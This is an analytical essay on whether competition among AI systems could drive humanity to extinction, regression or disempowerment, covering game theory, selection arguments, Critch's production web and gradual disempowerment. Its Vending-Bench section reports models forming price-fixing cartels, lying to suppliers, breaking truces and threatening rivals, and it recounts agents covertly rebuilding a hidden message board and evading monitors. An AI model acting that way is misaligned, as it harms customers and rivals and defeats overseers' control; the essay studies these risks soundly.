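# Whether competition between AI systems could lead civilisation to extinction or regression

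## What the claim says and the terms it uses

Competition between AI systems is one of several ways artificial intelligence might do lasting harm to civilisation. The claim is that this could happen if companies, governments and private people hand over more and more of their work to AI systems whose aims conflict, and no single system or human authority can overrule the rest. Each system would serve its own aim or its owner's, and between them they would use up, break or take over things that people need to live and govern themselves. Humanity would eventually die out, fall to a much lower level of knowledge and production, or stop developing for good. No system would have to aim at that result, and each might do exactly what its owner asked.

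An AI system here means a model (the trained program itself) together with the tools, memory and instructions it acts with. Most of the systems in question are agents. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) define an agent built on a language model as a system that repeatedly plans a step, acts through software tools and observes the outcome. Verbs such as "plan" and "compete" describe patterns in what such a system does and, as Reid and colleagues stress, don't imply human-like understanding or intent. A world is multipolar if several AI systems or AI-backed groups hold power and none can overrule the rest. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the opposite a singleton, a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level.

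The argument has three premises:

1. Competition among AI systems does serious harm.
2. Nothing stops it in time.
3. The damage becomes global and permanent.

The conclusion requires serious harm (H), the failure of everything that might have stopped it (N), and global and permanent damage (G). Its probability is P(H) × P(N given H) × P(G given H and N). If each factor is one half, the result is one in eight. The second factor may be higher than a look at today's regulators would suggest, because if AI systems are fast and numerous enough to do serious harm, regulators will probably struggle to keep up with them. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, don't assign probabilities, but they also call for separate arguments for the initial failure, its spread, the failure of safeguards and the loss of any means of recovery.

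The most common objection is to the third premise. In AI Impacts' *Arguments for AI x-risk from destructive multi-agent dynamics* (2024; "x-risk" is short for existential risk), Katja Grace and two co-authors grant that AI could make destructive competition worse, but they know of no case where such competition has ended in anything near extinction. They add that AI might also improve matters. For example, uncertainty about who is ahead intensifies arms races, and better information could ease them. The lack of a precedent is evidence, but not very strong evidence, because the competitors in every past contest were people, who could not ruin the conditions of human life without ruining themselves.

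The worry predates current AI systems. In 2001, the economist Robin Hanson concluded from a growth model that machine intelligence would have Malthusian effects on population and wages. Bostrom asked in 2004 whether open competition might eliminate the traits that make life worth having. The AI researcher Andrew Critch described the best-known scenario in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), in which AI-run companies crowd out humanity without any single person or system being the cause.

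For most of that time the systems did not exist. Even in February 2025, in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) still called groups of advanced agents relatively rare. By August 2026, Reid and colleagues, writing for the Australian government, reported that organisations were already running agents that process documents, answer customers and write code. These agents were starting to deal with agents from other organisations, some of them unknown parties on the open internet. Reid and colleagues distinguish settings by who governs them. Inside one company, a single organisation can change or switch off every agent. On a shared platform, several organisations follow agreed rules and each gives up some control. The open internet has no central authority, and failures can arise there that no single organisation can correct, which bears directly on the second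 premise.

### Where competition between AI systems begins and ends

Competition between AI systems occurs when they act on aims that cannot all be achieved. It differs from a race between developers, in which companies or states compete to build or deploy AI first. Writers often treat the two as the same thing. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) divides the dangers into malicious use, an AI race, organisational accidents and rogue AIs, and places natural selection among AI systems under the race. This is sensible for some purposes, since a race puts more systems into use with less testing. But a treaty that ended the race tomorrow would still leave many systems in use with conflicting aims.

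Two copies of one model count as competing systems if they have opposite orders. For example, a landlord and a tenant might each use the same company's model to negotiate a lease. One copy is instructed to seek a higher rent and the other a lower one, although there is only one developer and so no race. Such cases are realistic because, as Hammond and colleagues point out, software is easy to duplicate, so the developer of an expensive model will spread its cost over as many as millions of running copies. Conversely, two laboratories can race intensely even if their models never interact.

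Harmful competition is harder to distinguish from an AI takeover, in which one system seizes power, because a competition can end with one system in control. Suppose five AI systems fight for control of a country's data centres and one of them ends up as a singleton. The damage done during the fight is a result of competition, but what the winner does afterwards falls under takeover, because it would do the same if it had never had a rival.

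Escalation is hard to separate from human misuse. For example, a government might order its AI system to black out part of a rival's power grid. The rival's system retaliates on standing orders, and within an hour the exchange has gone far beyond anything either government wanted. The first blackout is misuse because a person wanted that harm, but the rest is competition because it required the responses of both systems. It would have happened even if each system had obeyed its government. Hammond and colleagues make the general point that aligning each AI agent with its own principal (the person or body it acts for) does not prevent conflict when the principals' interests diverge.

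### Extinction, collapse, regression, stagnation, disempowerment

"The end of civilisation" covers outcomes that have little in common. Discussions usually start from Bostrom's 2013 paper *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, which defines an existential catastrophe as the early extinction of intelligent life from Earth or the permanent and drastic loss of its potential. Bostrom divides these catastrophes into four classes based on "technological maturity", meaning a level of productivity and control over nature close to the highest possible. In human extinction, humanity dies out before reaching technological maturity. In permanent stagnation, humanity survives but never reaches it, because it collapses without recovering, levels off, or collapses repeatedly. In flawed realisation, humanity reaches technological maturity, but in an irremediably bad form. In subsequent ruination,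 humanity reaches it in a good form but later loses everything.

| Outcome | What happens | Place among Bostrom's classes |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | No human being remains alive | Human extinction, or subsequent ruination if it comes after maturity |
| Collapse | Population, production and political order fall far and fast across the world | None if people recover; permanent stagnation if they never do |
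| Regression | Knowledge, production or self-government drops to a lower level and stays there | Usually permanent stagnation |
| Stagnation | Development halts for good, without a fall | Permanent stagnation |
| Disempowerment | People lose the ability to steer society, even if they live in comfort | None if temporary; often flawed realisation if permanent |

The table's categories do not match Bostrom's exactly. He sorts outcomes by technology, so a society that permanently lost self-government while its machines kept improving would count as regression in the table and as flawed realisation in his scheme. Both schemes depend mostly on whether the loss is permanent. A collapse that killed half the world's people would be among the worst things that could happen, but it would not be an existential catastrophe if the survivors' descendants rebuilt. The rebuilt society need not resemble the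 present one, since Sienicki and Sienicki ask only whether enough capacity remains for a viable human future.

Evidence for one of these outcomes is rarely evidence for another. A financial crash caused by trading systems would be evidence of serious harm, and perhaps a first step in an argument about collapse, but it would have almost no bearing on extinction. People live in every climate, many of them far from any financial centre, and Sienicki and Sienicki hold that an argument for extinction must explain why survival and adaptation would fail everywhere. Conversely, proof that a few thousand islanders could survive any disaster would count heavily against extinction but hardly at all against regression, since the islanders might farm by hand for ever.

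Disempowerment needs different evidence, namely how many consequential decisions people have passed to AI systems and whether they could still take those decisions back. Sienicki and Sienicki note that delegation alone does not establish disempowerment, because people may keep the right to decide and the means to replace the system. Rapid economic growth counts against stagnation but not against disempowerment. In Critch's scenario, companies produce great wealth at very low prices while people lose control of them.

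### Why each system may choose the harmful course

Game theory has a standard explanation for how capable players bring about a result that all of them dislike. For example, two rival firms might each be run by an AI system that must decide whether to test a new production process fully (careful) or skip the tests (reckless). A reckless firm undercuts a careful one and takes its customers. If both are reckless, neither gains customers and both pay for the accidents. The first number in each cell is firm A's payoff.

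| | Firm B careful | Firm B reckless |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A careful** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Firm A reckless** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B is careful, A gets 3 for care and 4 for recklessness. If B is reckless, A gets 0 for care and 1 for recklessness. So A does better by being reckless whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore skip the tests and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by being careful. This is the prisoner's dilemma, which goes back to an experiment that Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher ran at the RAND Corporation in 1950, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997). Mutual recklessness is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only its own.

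This result depends on the order of the payoffs. If customers fled at the first accident, so that a reckless firm earned only 2 against a careful one, each firm would do best to be careful when the other was, and both could stay careful. Anyone who applies the dilemma to real AI systems therefore has to show that recklessness brings a higher payoff than care. The table also counts only the two firms' payoffs. Even if their accidents did a hundred times as much damage to the neighbours as to the firms, the firms would have the same reason to skip the tests.

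Repeating the game can change the outcome. Let δ be the chance, after each round, that another round follows. Suppose B stays careful until A is reckless once, and from then on is always reckless. A can expect a total of 3/(1 − δ) if it stays careful. If it turns reckless, it gets 4 once and 1 in every later round, for an expected total of 4 + δ/(1 − δ). Staying careful is at least as good for A when δ is one third or more. The mathematician John Nash saw in the early 1950s that a strategy of this kind is an equilibrium when the end is uncertain. When everyone knows which round is the last, nobody has a reason to be careful in that round, hence none in the round before it, and so on back to the start. Repetition also offers little protection against an act so destructive or decisive that the victim cannot respond in a later round, and the third premise is about acts and processes of roughly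 that kind.

Communication alone does not change the payoffs. Even if B promises to be careful, A still gains by being reckless, and so does B. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, tested nine language models on six games of this general type. Each model saw a public announcement of what it and the others would do, then chose in private, with no penalty for departing from the announcement. The models departed from it in 56.6% of scenarios. The experimenters had written the announcements, so the models had not chosen these commitments themselves, and some of the departures hurt nobody. The result still gives some reason to doubt agreements that rest on goodwill.

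Enforcement changes the payoffs themselves. In the example any certain fine above 1 for recklessness makes care the better choice whatever the rival does. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, compared several such remedies. They told six models to maximise their own points in four social dilemmas, and measured how much of the possible gain from full cooperation the models achieved:

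| Arrangement | Share of the gain from full cooperation |
|---|---|
| None, one round only | 7% |
| Reputation with changing partners | 23–32% |
| Repetition with the same partner | 59% |
| A mediator that acts for those who delegate to it | 70% |
| Contracts with payments between players | 80% |

Tewolde and colleagues then simulated a population in which the better-scoring models became more common. The figure dropped to 2% with no arrangement in place, but rose to 99% or more under repetition, mediation and contracts. Selection pressure can therefore raise or lower the figure, depending on the rules.

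Payoffs do not fully determine behaviour. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026), copies of a single model played in groups, each deciding how many of 20 tokens to contribute, with no manager and no messages. Claude cooperated in 100% of cases (though it gave only half its tokens), GPT-4o in 99.7%, Grok in 16% and Qwen in none. Yet in the contribution game that Tewolde and colleagues used, GPT-4o withheld its contribution about 80% of the time. The instruction to maximise points may explain part of the difference. Playing against copies may also contribute, since a system that expects its copies to choose as it does has a reason to cooperate. Cooperation among copies is therefore weak evidence about how a mixed population of systems would behave when their owners want to win.

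The contracts in *CoopEval* had the further advantage that the game carried them out. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) covers agents that could break their agreements. Agents acting as customers often broke agreements with cooperative suppliers, and a preliminary analysis of their reasoning classed 93.6% of these breaches as deliberate. Breaches continued even when the terms were easy to keep, so difficulty was not the cause. Outside a laboratory, a contract between AI systems is therefore about as reliable as the authority that enforces it, and in a multipolar world that authority may be missing where the stakes are highest.

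### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

The two firms illustrate only one way a group of AI systems can fail. The most widely used classification, by Hammond and colleagues, sorts failures by the agents' goals and by whether people want the agents to cooperate.

Miscoordination occurs when agents share a goal but fail to reach it together. Hammond and colleagues trained two copies of an old model, GPT-3.5, to drive, one by American rules and one by Indian rules. Under these rules, drivers yield to emergency vehicles on opposite sides of the road. The two copies failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, while untrained copies failed in 2.

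Conflict occurs when agents with different goals reach an outcome that could have been better for at least one of them without being worse for any of the others. This definition is broader than the everyday one. It includes wars and lawsuits, but also the two reckless firms and fishing fleets that empty a lake without fighting each other.

Collusion is cooperation that people do not want. After German petrol stations took up pricing algorithms in 2017, margins rose by 28% where two competitors shared a market. Caution was profitable for both sellers, and motorists paid for it.

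Two other terms, mismanagement and harmful rivalry, group these cases differently. Mismanagement is harm to something that AI systems share or run, through neglect, overuse or failed coordination. It includes miscoordination and any conflict in which no one attacks anyone else, such as the emptied lake. Harmful rivalry is the rest of conflict, where systems try to outdo, block or defeat one another. The difference is whether the system would act the same way with no rival to beat. A fishing system that takes too much because its owner sells fish is mismanaging the lake, while one that does so to starve a competitor is engaged in harmful rivalry. Collusion is neither, because the colluding systems work together successfully. It is relevant to the second premise instead, because many safety schemes use one AI system to check another and fail if the two cooperate.

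Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to ease as AI systems get better at communicating and at predicting one another. They do not expect the same of conflict and collusion, which may get worse as the systems become more capable, because in those cases the agents' own goals diverge from the result people want.

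## Selection among AI systems

AI systems change from one version to the next. Companies copy and extend the systems that earn money or win contests and retire the rest, so traits that help a system earn or win tend to become more common. If deceiving customers or crippling rivals helps, deceptive and aggressive systems will spread even if no developer set out to build them. Removing the worst of them would not remove the pressure that produced them, so the argument bears on the second premise as well as the first.

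### Hanson, Bostrom and Alexander

Robin Hanson applied this reasoning to space travel before he applied it to AI. His paper "Burning the Cosmic Commons" (1998) models colonisers who spread from star to star. A lineage gets the next star only if its ships arrive first. If one lineage spends half of each star's resources on ships and half on a comfortable life, while another spends nearly everything on ships, the second lineage will eventually hold the frontier, whatever the first colonisers wanted, and most of the resources will have gone into staying ahead. The result holds only if nobody can enforce a limit at the frontier. That is plausible when the frontier moves at close to the speed of light, but less so on Earth, where an overseer's signal can reach any computer in a fraction of a second.

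Hanson's "Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence" (2001) models how machine intelligence affects wages. In the model, machines at first make people more productive and wages rise, but later they mostly replace people. A firm can buy another machine worker whenever a copy earns more than it costs. If a copy that does an accountant's work costs $2 an hour to run and accountants earn $20, firms add copies until the rate for accounting falls to about $2. If computers then halve in price, the rate falls to $1. A machine that charged more than its running costs would be replaced by a copy that charged less. Total output grows at least ten times faster than before, but consumption per worker falls as fast as computer prices do. People cannot live on such wages, but those who own land or shares could still prosper, so low wages alone do not imply extinction.

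In "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004), Bostrom considers what open competition would do to "uploads", human minds that run as software. In one scenario, the uploads that give up hobbies, friendship and rest earn more and can afford more copies of themselves, until almost everyone alive works all the time. In another, uploads replace parts of their own thinking with better modules bought from specialists, until no person remains, and perhaps nothing conscious, though the economy keeps growing. One objection is that play, art and humour evolved because they were useful, partly as signals of health and wit that are hard to fake. Bostrom answers that they might stop being useful, since software minds could prove their abilities more directly and with fewer resources.

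The blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander generalised the idea in "Meditations on Moloch" (2014). He imagines an island where the first rats have so much food that they spend their days making art. Once their descendants fill the island, one sect gives up art to look for food full time and raises more young. The others must do the same or starve. In the end no rat makes art, and the rats are about as well off relative to one another as before. Alexander thinks the same thing happens wherever competitors can trade something they value for an advantage. In his account, spare resources, physical limits, the need to please customers and voters, and coordination have limited the process so far, but he expects technology to weaken most of these. The need to please matters most for current AI systems, because a system that nobody wants to use does not spread.

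All three writers assumed that what people value conflicts with what wins. Sometimes it does not.

### Hendrycks's argument

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, applied the idea to AI systems. His argument rests on the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection, none of which requires genes or living things.

- **Variation.** Individuals differ. Hendrycks expects many different AI systems, because an army, a company and a private user want different things, and each will adapt a general model to its own purposes.
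- **Retention.** Later versions resemble earlier ones. This is true when developers modify an existing model or when one system imitates another. It is true even when developers train a model from scratch, since they reuse the designs, data and training environments that worked before.
- **Differential fitness.** Some variants spread faster than others. Hendrycks compares AI systems with web browsers. Internet Explorer lost its users as websites outgrew it, and Microsoft replaced it with a browser built on the same technology as its rival, Chrome.

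AI development clearly meets all three conditions. The controversial claim is that selection would favour harmful traits. Hendrycks calls behaviour selfish if it helps a system propagate, often at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends this. Suppose one company tells its agent "don't break the law" and another says "don't get caught breaking the law". The second agent can do everything the first can and more, so Hendrycks expects it to win more often. He expects the same of agents that manipulate people, gather power or avoid being switched off. In nature, altruism evolves mainly among relatives and among animals that can return favours. Hendrycks thinks neither mechanism would protect people, because they are not related to AI systems and would have little to offer systems that surpass them at everything.

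Hendrycks defines selfishness too broadly to support his conclusion. He says that a system often behaves selfishly when it takes over a task and leaves a person jobless, but by that standard spreadsheets that displaced bookkeepers were selfish too. His argument holds only if narrower traits, such as deception and power-seeking, are profitable. An agent with more options does not always have an advantage, since customers may prefer one that cannot break the law, just as depositors prefer a bank whose managers cannot empty the vault.

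### How fast a trait spreads

The replicator equation, a standard tool of evolutionary game theory, shows how quickly a profitable trait takes over. Let p be the share of systems with a trait, such as a readiness to lie to suppliers. In each cycle of copying, systems with the trait multiply by a factor a and the others by a factor b. The share in the next cycle is

p′ = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

Each cycle therefore multiplies the ratio of systems with the trait to systems without it, p/(1 − p), by a/b. If copying is continuous, dp/dt = p(1 − p)s, where s is the growth rate of systems with the trait minus the growth rate of systems without it.

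Suppose that 1% of systems have the trait and that they multiply 5% faster, so that a/b is 1.05. The ratio of systems with the trait to those without it starts at 1 to 99 and reaches 1 to 1 after ln 99 / ln 1.05, or about 94 cycles. The early growth is easy to miss because the trait's share is still below 3% after 20 cycles. The share passes 10% after about 49 cycles and 90% after about 139.

Ninety-four cycles take more than 23 years if each cycle is a new model released every three months, less than two years if it is a weekly revision of an agent's instructions and tools, and about four days if agents copy themselves every hour. Habits that users can change by editing instructions could therefore spread much faster than habits that come from training.

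Buyers and regulators can reverse the process. If fines and lost customers reduce the growth of systems with the trait by 7 percentage points, a/b falls to 0.98 and the trait becomes rarer. Any penalty of more than 5 points has this effect. If regulators wait until half of all systems have the trait, the 7-point penalty takes about 227 cycles to bring that share down to 1%. If they catch only one in ten offenders in each cycle, each one caught has to lose more than 50 points of growth.

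Imperfect detection has a worse effect. Suppose one system in 10,000 has the trait and escapes detection. These systems keep their 5% advantage, so they reach half the population after about 189 cycles. That is only twice as long as in the first example, although they start out a hundred times rarer. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, William Anderson of the Cooperative AI Foundation describes a similar problem in training. He argues that adding an AI monitor will not solve it while bad behaviour still earns high rewards, because models will be under pressure to behave badly in subtler ways.

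The example assumes a constant advantage, but the advantage often varies. Liars do well among trusting partners, but partners become wary as lying spreads. If the advantage is 5% when liars are rare and falls steadily to minus 5% when everyone lies, liars settle at half the population. The rules also matter, as they did in the *CoopEval* simulations. The equation gives only the consequences of a set of payoffs, so the payoffs themselves have to be determined separately.

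### Domestication

People currently decide which AI systems get copied, so they largely determine which traits selection favours. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich base their reply to Hendrycks on this fact in *The Selfish Machine?* (2024). They accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions but point out that dog breeding does too. Dogs vary, they inherit their temperament, and some have more puppies than others. Yet breeders often produce docile dogs, because they kill aggressive ones or stop them from breeding. Boudry and Friederich consider a population domesticated if people control its reproduction, and they argue that this is still true of AI systems because people decide which ones to develop and release. They accuse Hendrycks of using the minimal definition of selection to show that it applies to AI, then drawing conclusions that follow only from the blind selection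 found in the wild.

Boudry and Friederich also draw on the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who treats Darwinian evolution as a matter of degree. In the clearest cases, small random changes pass from parents to offspring. AI developers instead make large deliberate changes and borrow ideas from unrelated systems, and Boudry and Friederich think this weakens selection somewhat. I agree about deliberate changes, but I think borrowing strengthens selection, at least for profitable traits. Bacteria pass genes for antibiotic resistance to unrelated bacteria, which makes resistance spread faster.

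One objection is that a highly capable system might work out what its breeders want and hide its real aims. Boudry and Friederich reply that a system would do this only if it were already selfish, so the objection assumes the selfishness it is meant to explain. They add that selection could produce such deception only if it grew over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against it.

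The best reply to Boudry and Friederich is that the breeders of AI systems also compete with each other. A company that rejects a ruthless but profitable system may lose business to one that keeps it. Owners also have less reason to object when a system harms other people instead of them. A pricing agent that forms a cartel, for example, is obedient from its owner's point of view. Boudry and Friederich concede much of this when they note that people have bred some dogs to be vicious, that an army might do the same with AI, and that "domesticated" therefore does not mean "safe".

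Breeders can also get traits they never wanted. People who bred bulldogs for flat faces ended up with dogs that struggle to breathe. Training can likewise give an AI system unwanted traits, even if the system was not selfish beforehand, because it is rewarded for what the grader sees. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 4.8 reports that in roughly 0.1% of training episodes the model speculated about how to satisfy a grader in ways that departed from the task's stated intent. Anthropic called this the most concerning trend in the model's training, although it found no resulting increase in bad behaviour.

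Both sides agree that AI systems could become dangerous if domestication ended. Boudry and Friederich say that AI systems would "go feral" if they copied themselves without human supervision and competed for computing power and money, and that this could gravely endanger society. In his Quillette article *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry calls natural selection a proven way of producing selfish and aggressive creatures, whether biological or digital. Even then, the selection might not be blind, since intelligent systems could plan their own successors.

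An incident at OpenAI gives a faint idea of what feral systems might be like. During a cyberattack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents coordinated through a hidden message board. OpenAI unknowingly cleared the board, and the agents eventually set it up again. Anderson argues that any process that removes such groups will leave the most covert and persistent ones. That is plausible, but the incident is evidence only of persistence, because no variant displaced another.

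### Cartels and threats in Vending-Bench Arena

The most detailed evidence on competitive training comes from simulated vending machines. Andon Labs, a company that studies AI-run businesses, built *Vending-Bench 2*, a test in which a model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine business for a simulated year. Its score is its final bank balance. In Vending-Bench Arena, several models run machines at the same location, where they can undercut one another, trade and exchange messages.

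Futurism reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 formed a price-fixing cartel in the Arena. According to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Opus 4.6 and two later models, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, also lied about paying refunds and used their control of supplies to dictate a competitor's prices.

Anthropic found that training Opus 4.7 in business skills and resistance to hostile agents had inadvertently contributed to misaligned behaviour, including dishonesty. It removed that training for Opus 4.8. The new model made less money, which Anthropic said was because it was easier to swindle and worse at negotiating. Andon Labs found that it sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, and accepted supplier prices about twice as high.

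This is an unusually direct case of competitive training producing dishonesty that nobody wanted, and of a developer giving up some performance to remove it. The missing training may explain only part of the lost income, though. Opus 4.8 did much better when Andon Labs had it reason less, perhaps because long reasoning made it condense its memory more often. Anderson writes that the bad behaviour disappeared, but Andon Labs found that Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, though less often than its predecessors. In one case it raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34% after agreeing to a cartel. It also frequently threatened rivals with a price war if they abandoned the agreed prices.

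Later models returned to collusion or deception. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 was the only model to initiate price collusion in the Arena against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. It also planned to make a competitor dependent on it for supplies. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Claude Opus 5 broke 11 truces, while a GPT model broke two and Kimi broke one. Opus 5 recognised at one point that price-fixing could violate American competition law, but later moved towards similar schemes. Its successor, Opus 5.5, considered and rejected collusion about thirty times but still lied to suppliers, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

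If dishonesty were the key to profit, the most dishonest models should have earned the most. They did not:

| Model | Average balance after a year alone | Conduct reported by Andon Labs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers; kept goods it had not paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined cartels in all six Arena games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals; hid duplicate shipments |
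| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers; refused refunds; never colluded |

Five models are too few to establish a pattern, and they differ in much besides honesty. Still, the most profitable model was the honest one, so a developer can improve a system's business results without making it deceptive. But deception may be an easy way for a particular model to earn more, and training can produce it before producing honest methods that are harder to learn.

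All these results are harder to interpret because the models suspect they are being tested. Opus 4.8 was often aware that it was in a simulation. That could make it behave worse than it would in a real business, because no real person gets hurt, or better, because it expects punishment. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a more extreme case in which Claude Fable 5.2 recalled the paper behind the test, treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap and placed only small orders.

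Competition can also worsen behaviour within a single generation of agents, without any selection. *Claude Coke* (Hollbeck, Peters and colleagues, 2026) simulated an economy of small businesses run by AI agents, and many of the businesses went bankrupt. Pressure to recover losses changed which tools the agents used, and the available tools included harmful ones such as dark-web services.

Evidence that markets select for deception is much weaker. Customers do not choose a model for its record of forming cartels, and Anthropic released Opus 4.8 even though it was worse at business than its predecessor. The changes from Opus 4.6 to Opus 5.5 look more like domestication than wild evolution, because Anthropic noticed a bad trait and acted against it. But the trait came back, so Anthropic had not removed it for good.

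### Which outcome the argument reaches

Selection leads most directly to the loss of what people value. If leisure, honesty or self-government puts a competitor at a disadvantage, and competition continues for long enough without effective rules, these things become rare. Bostrom and Alexander feared this outcome. It could happen without anyone dying, and in Bostrom's later scheme it would usually count as flawed realisation.

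While people own AI systems and pay for their services, a system spreads by being useful to somebody. In the vending tests, the systems harmed suppliers, rivals and customers while the owner's bank balance grew. For AI systems to displace people, selection would have to work against owners as well. That would require AI systems to obtain money, computing power and copies of themselves without human approval, or businesses to stop needing people as workers and customers.

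Selection could make AI systems indifferent to people, but indifferent systems would cause human extinction only if they also took or destroyed what people everywhere need to live, and nobody could stop them. Hendrycks writes mainly about humanity losing control of its future, and his argument supports that conclusion better than it supports extinction.

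## AI-run businesses and governments that no longer depend on people

Competition can harm the owners of AI systems, and everyone else, once businesses stop needing people as workers and customers. This can happen without any AI system attacking anyone, because an organisation that lets AI systems decide may be cheaper to run and faster than one that waits for a person. Its rivals then have to do the same or shrink. People could hand over production and government through a series of individually reasonable decisions, until both run without human labour, consent or understanding.

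### What human review costs a firm

Suppose two firms process insurance claims with the same AI system, but only firm A pays people to check every decision. All other costs, including a normal profit, come to $10 a claim for both. Review costs A another $2 a claim, while firm B loses an average of $0.50 a claim on mistakes that a reviewer would have caught. A's total cost is therefore $12 a claim and B's is $10.50, a gap of $1.50.

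If other firms can copy B, competition pushes the price of an unreviewed claim down to $10.50. A can charge more only if customers value the review. If they will pay $1 extra, A receives $11.50 for a claim that costs it $12, so it loses $0.50 per claim. The careful firm fails whenever the cost gap is larger than the extra amount customers will pay. If A handles a million claims a year and has $1 million in reserve, it lasts two years.

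Harm to outsiders is not part of this calculation. If B's mistakes also cost policyholders $3 per claim, and the policyholders cannot sue, then A's review prevents $3.50 of damage for $2, but A still goes out of business. A law that made B pay $0.50 of that $3 would let A break even.

A could also check less. Suppose its reviewers look only at the riskiest quarter of claims and catch half of the mistakes. Review then costs $0.50 a claim and the remaining mistakes cost $0.25, so the gap with B shrinks to $0.25, and A easily stays in business. Competition is therefore more likely to reduce human control gradually than to end it all at once. But the pressure to cut review continues. B's mistakes cost it less as AI systems become more reliable, and customers who would pay $1 extra on a $10.50 claim probably won't if cheaper computing brings the price down to $1.50. Keep The Future Human's *What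 happens if we build AGI on our current path?* describes the likely end point, in which the system's advice is good so often that chief executives and military commanders do little except click "yes, go ahead".

### The production web

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* tells a story in which this pressure leads to extinction. In Critch's story, competing technology companies sell managers a tool that reads a firm's accounts and messages and recommends decisions. Managers discover that the tool can direct their staff without them. Firms that automate their decisions gain an advantage over their competitors. Soon nearly every industry uses the tool, and in some firms it replaces the chief executive.

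The most automated firms negotiate faster and more inventively, so they increasingly trade with one another. Firms in materials, property, construction and utilities join with robotic manufacturers in a network that needs nothing from outside, which Critch calls the production web. Software and robots replace the remaining workers, who leave with generous retirement packages. Goods become plentiful and very cheap. Banks run by people are too slow for the network, so the firms switch to digital currencies, and regulators can no longer trace their payments. The courts are little help, because antitrust cases depend on whether consumers are worse off, and consumers seem to be doing very well.

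At this stage, the firms' own boards cannot tell whether the firms are serving people or merely appeasing them. By the time people agree that something is wrong, they depend on the firms for basic needs and cannot get past the firms' defences. The firms no longer have to please anyone, so less of what they make goes to people. Industry gradually uses up or destroys things that people need and machines do not, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen, until nobody can survive.

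That last step requires more than ordinary market competition. People who still own farmland have no reason to sell the fields that feed them, so the firms would have to take the land, poison it, or make it too expensive to keep. Losing farmland and water is also more plausible than losing oxygen, since burning all known fossil fuel reserves would use up less than 1% of the oxygen in the air.

Critch retells the story in several versions. In one, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, the banks automate and keep up, and regulators demand detailed reports, but some countries relax their rules to attract the firms, and stricter countries have to follow or lose importance. In the fastest version, self-running organisations trade in a new digital currency. They have deals with almost every major company by day 150, give away houses within a year, and in the second year begin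 to cover the Earth with factories that build more factories. Three of them divide the planet into sectors and fortify these in case they go to war with each other.

### Why changing one company may not stop it

All these versions end the same way because each includes competitive pressure to produce. Critch calls this pattern a robust agent-agnostic process. "Robust" means it returns to its course after a disturbance, and "agent-agnostic" means it does not matter who carries out which step. The example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep walking and that person catches up, and the group arrives no matter who is in front. In the production web, slow producers lose business to faster ones regardless of whether managers or engineers lose their jobs first.

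Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who helped develop the concept, wrote in a comment as tkgilbert that roles such as producer and consumer explain these outcomes better than the choices of particular firms do. The relevant questions are then whether there are monopolies or unions, and whether companies have captured their regulators.

Critch concludes that aligning or shutting down one AI system or company would not be enough, and might be harder than changing the structure around it, just as it can be easier to persuade the whole group to skip the restaurant than one member to stay behind. In the insurance example, closing firm B achieves nothing if firm C can open with the same methods a month later, while a rule that makes every firm pay for its mistakes changes the result for all of them.

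The conclusion depends on how easily others can replace an actor. Many firms can process claims, but very few can make the most advanced chips, and a government that controls a very large market can set terms that firms will accept rather than leave. One such actor might stop the process or slow it a lot. This fails when firms can move elsewhere and prosper, as in Critch's version with the lax countries. Processes of this kind can also protect people. Critch endorses a proposal by Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield for a market in which regulators compete to find better ways of controlling AI.

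### Gradual disempowerment

Critch's story is mainly about companies. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument to culture and the state. Companies, cultures and states serve people partly because people deliberately control them, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think a less visible reason may matter more, which is that economies, cultures and states have never been able to function without people.

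In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and pay for labour has stayed near 60% for over a century. Strangers grow, ship and brew coffee for a customer because she has money, and she has money mainly because she works. If AI systems did the work, the money would by default go elsewhere, and those strangers would lose their reason to supply her. People might get little warning from their wages. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues adapted from work by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, wages rise for a time and then collapse before automation is complete.

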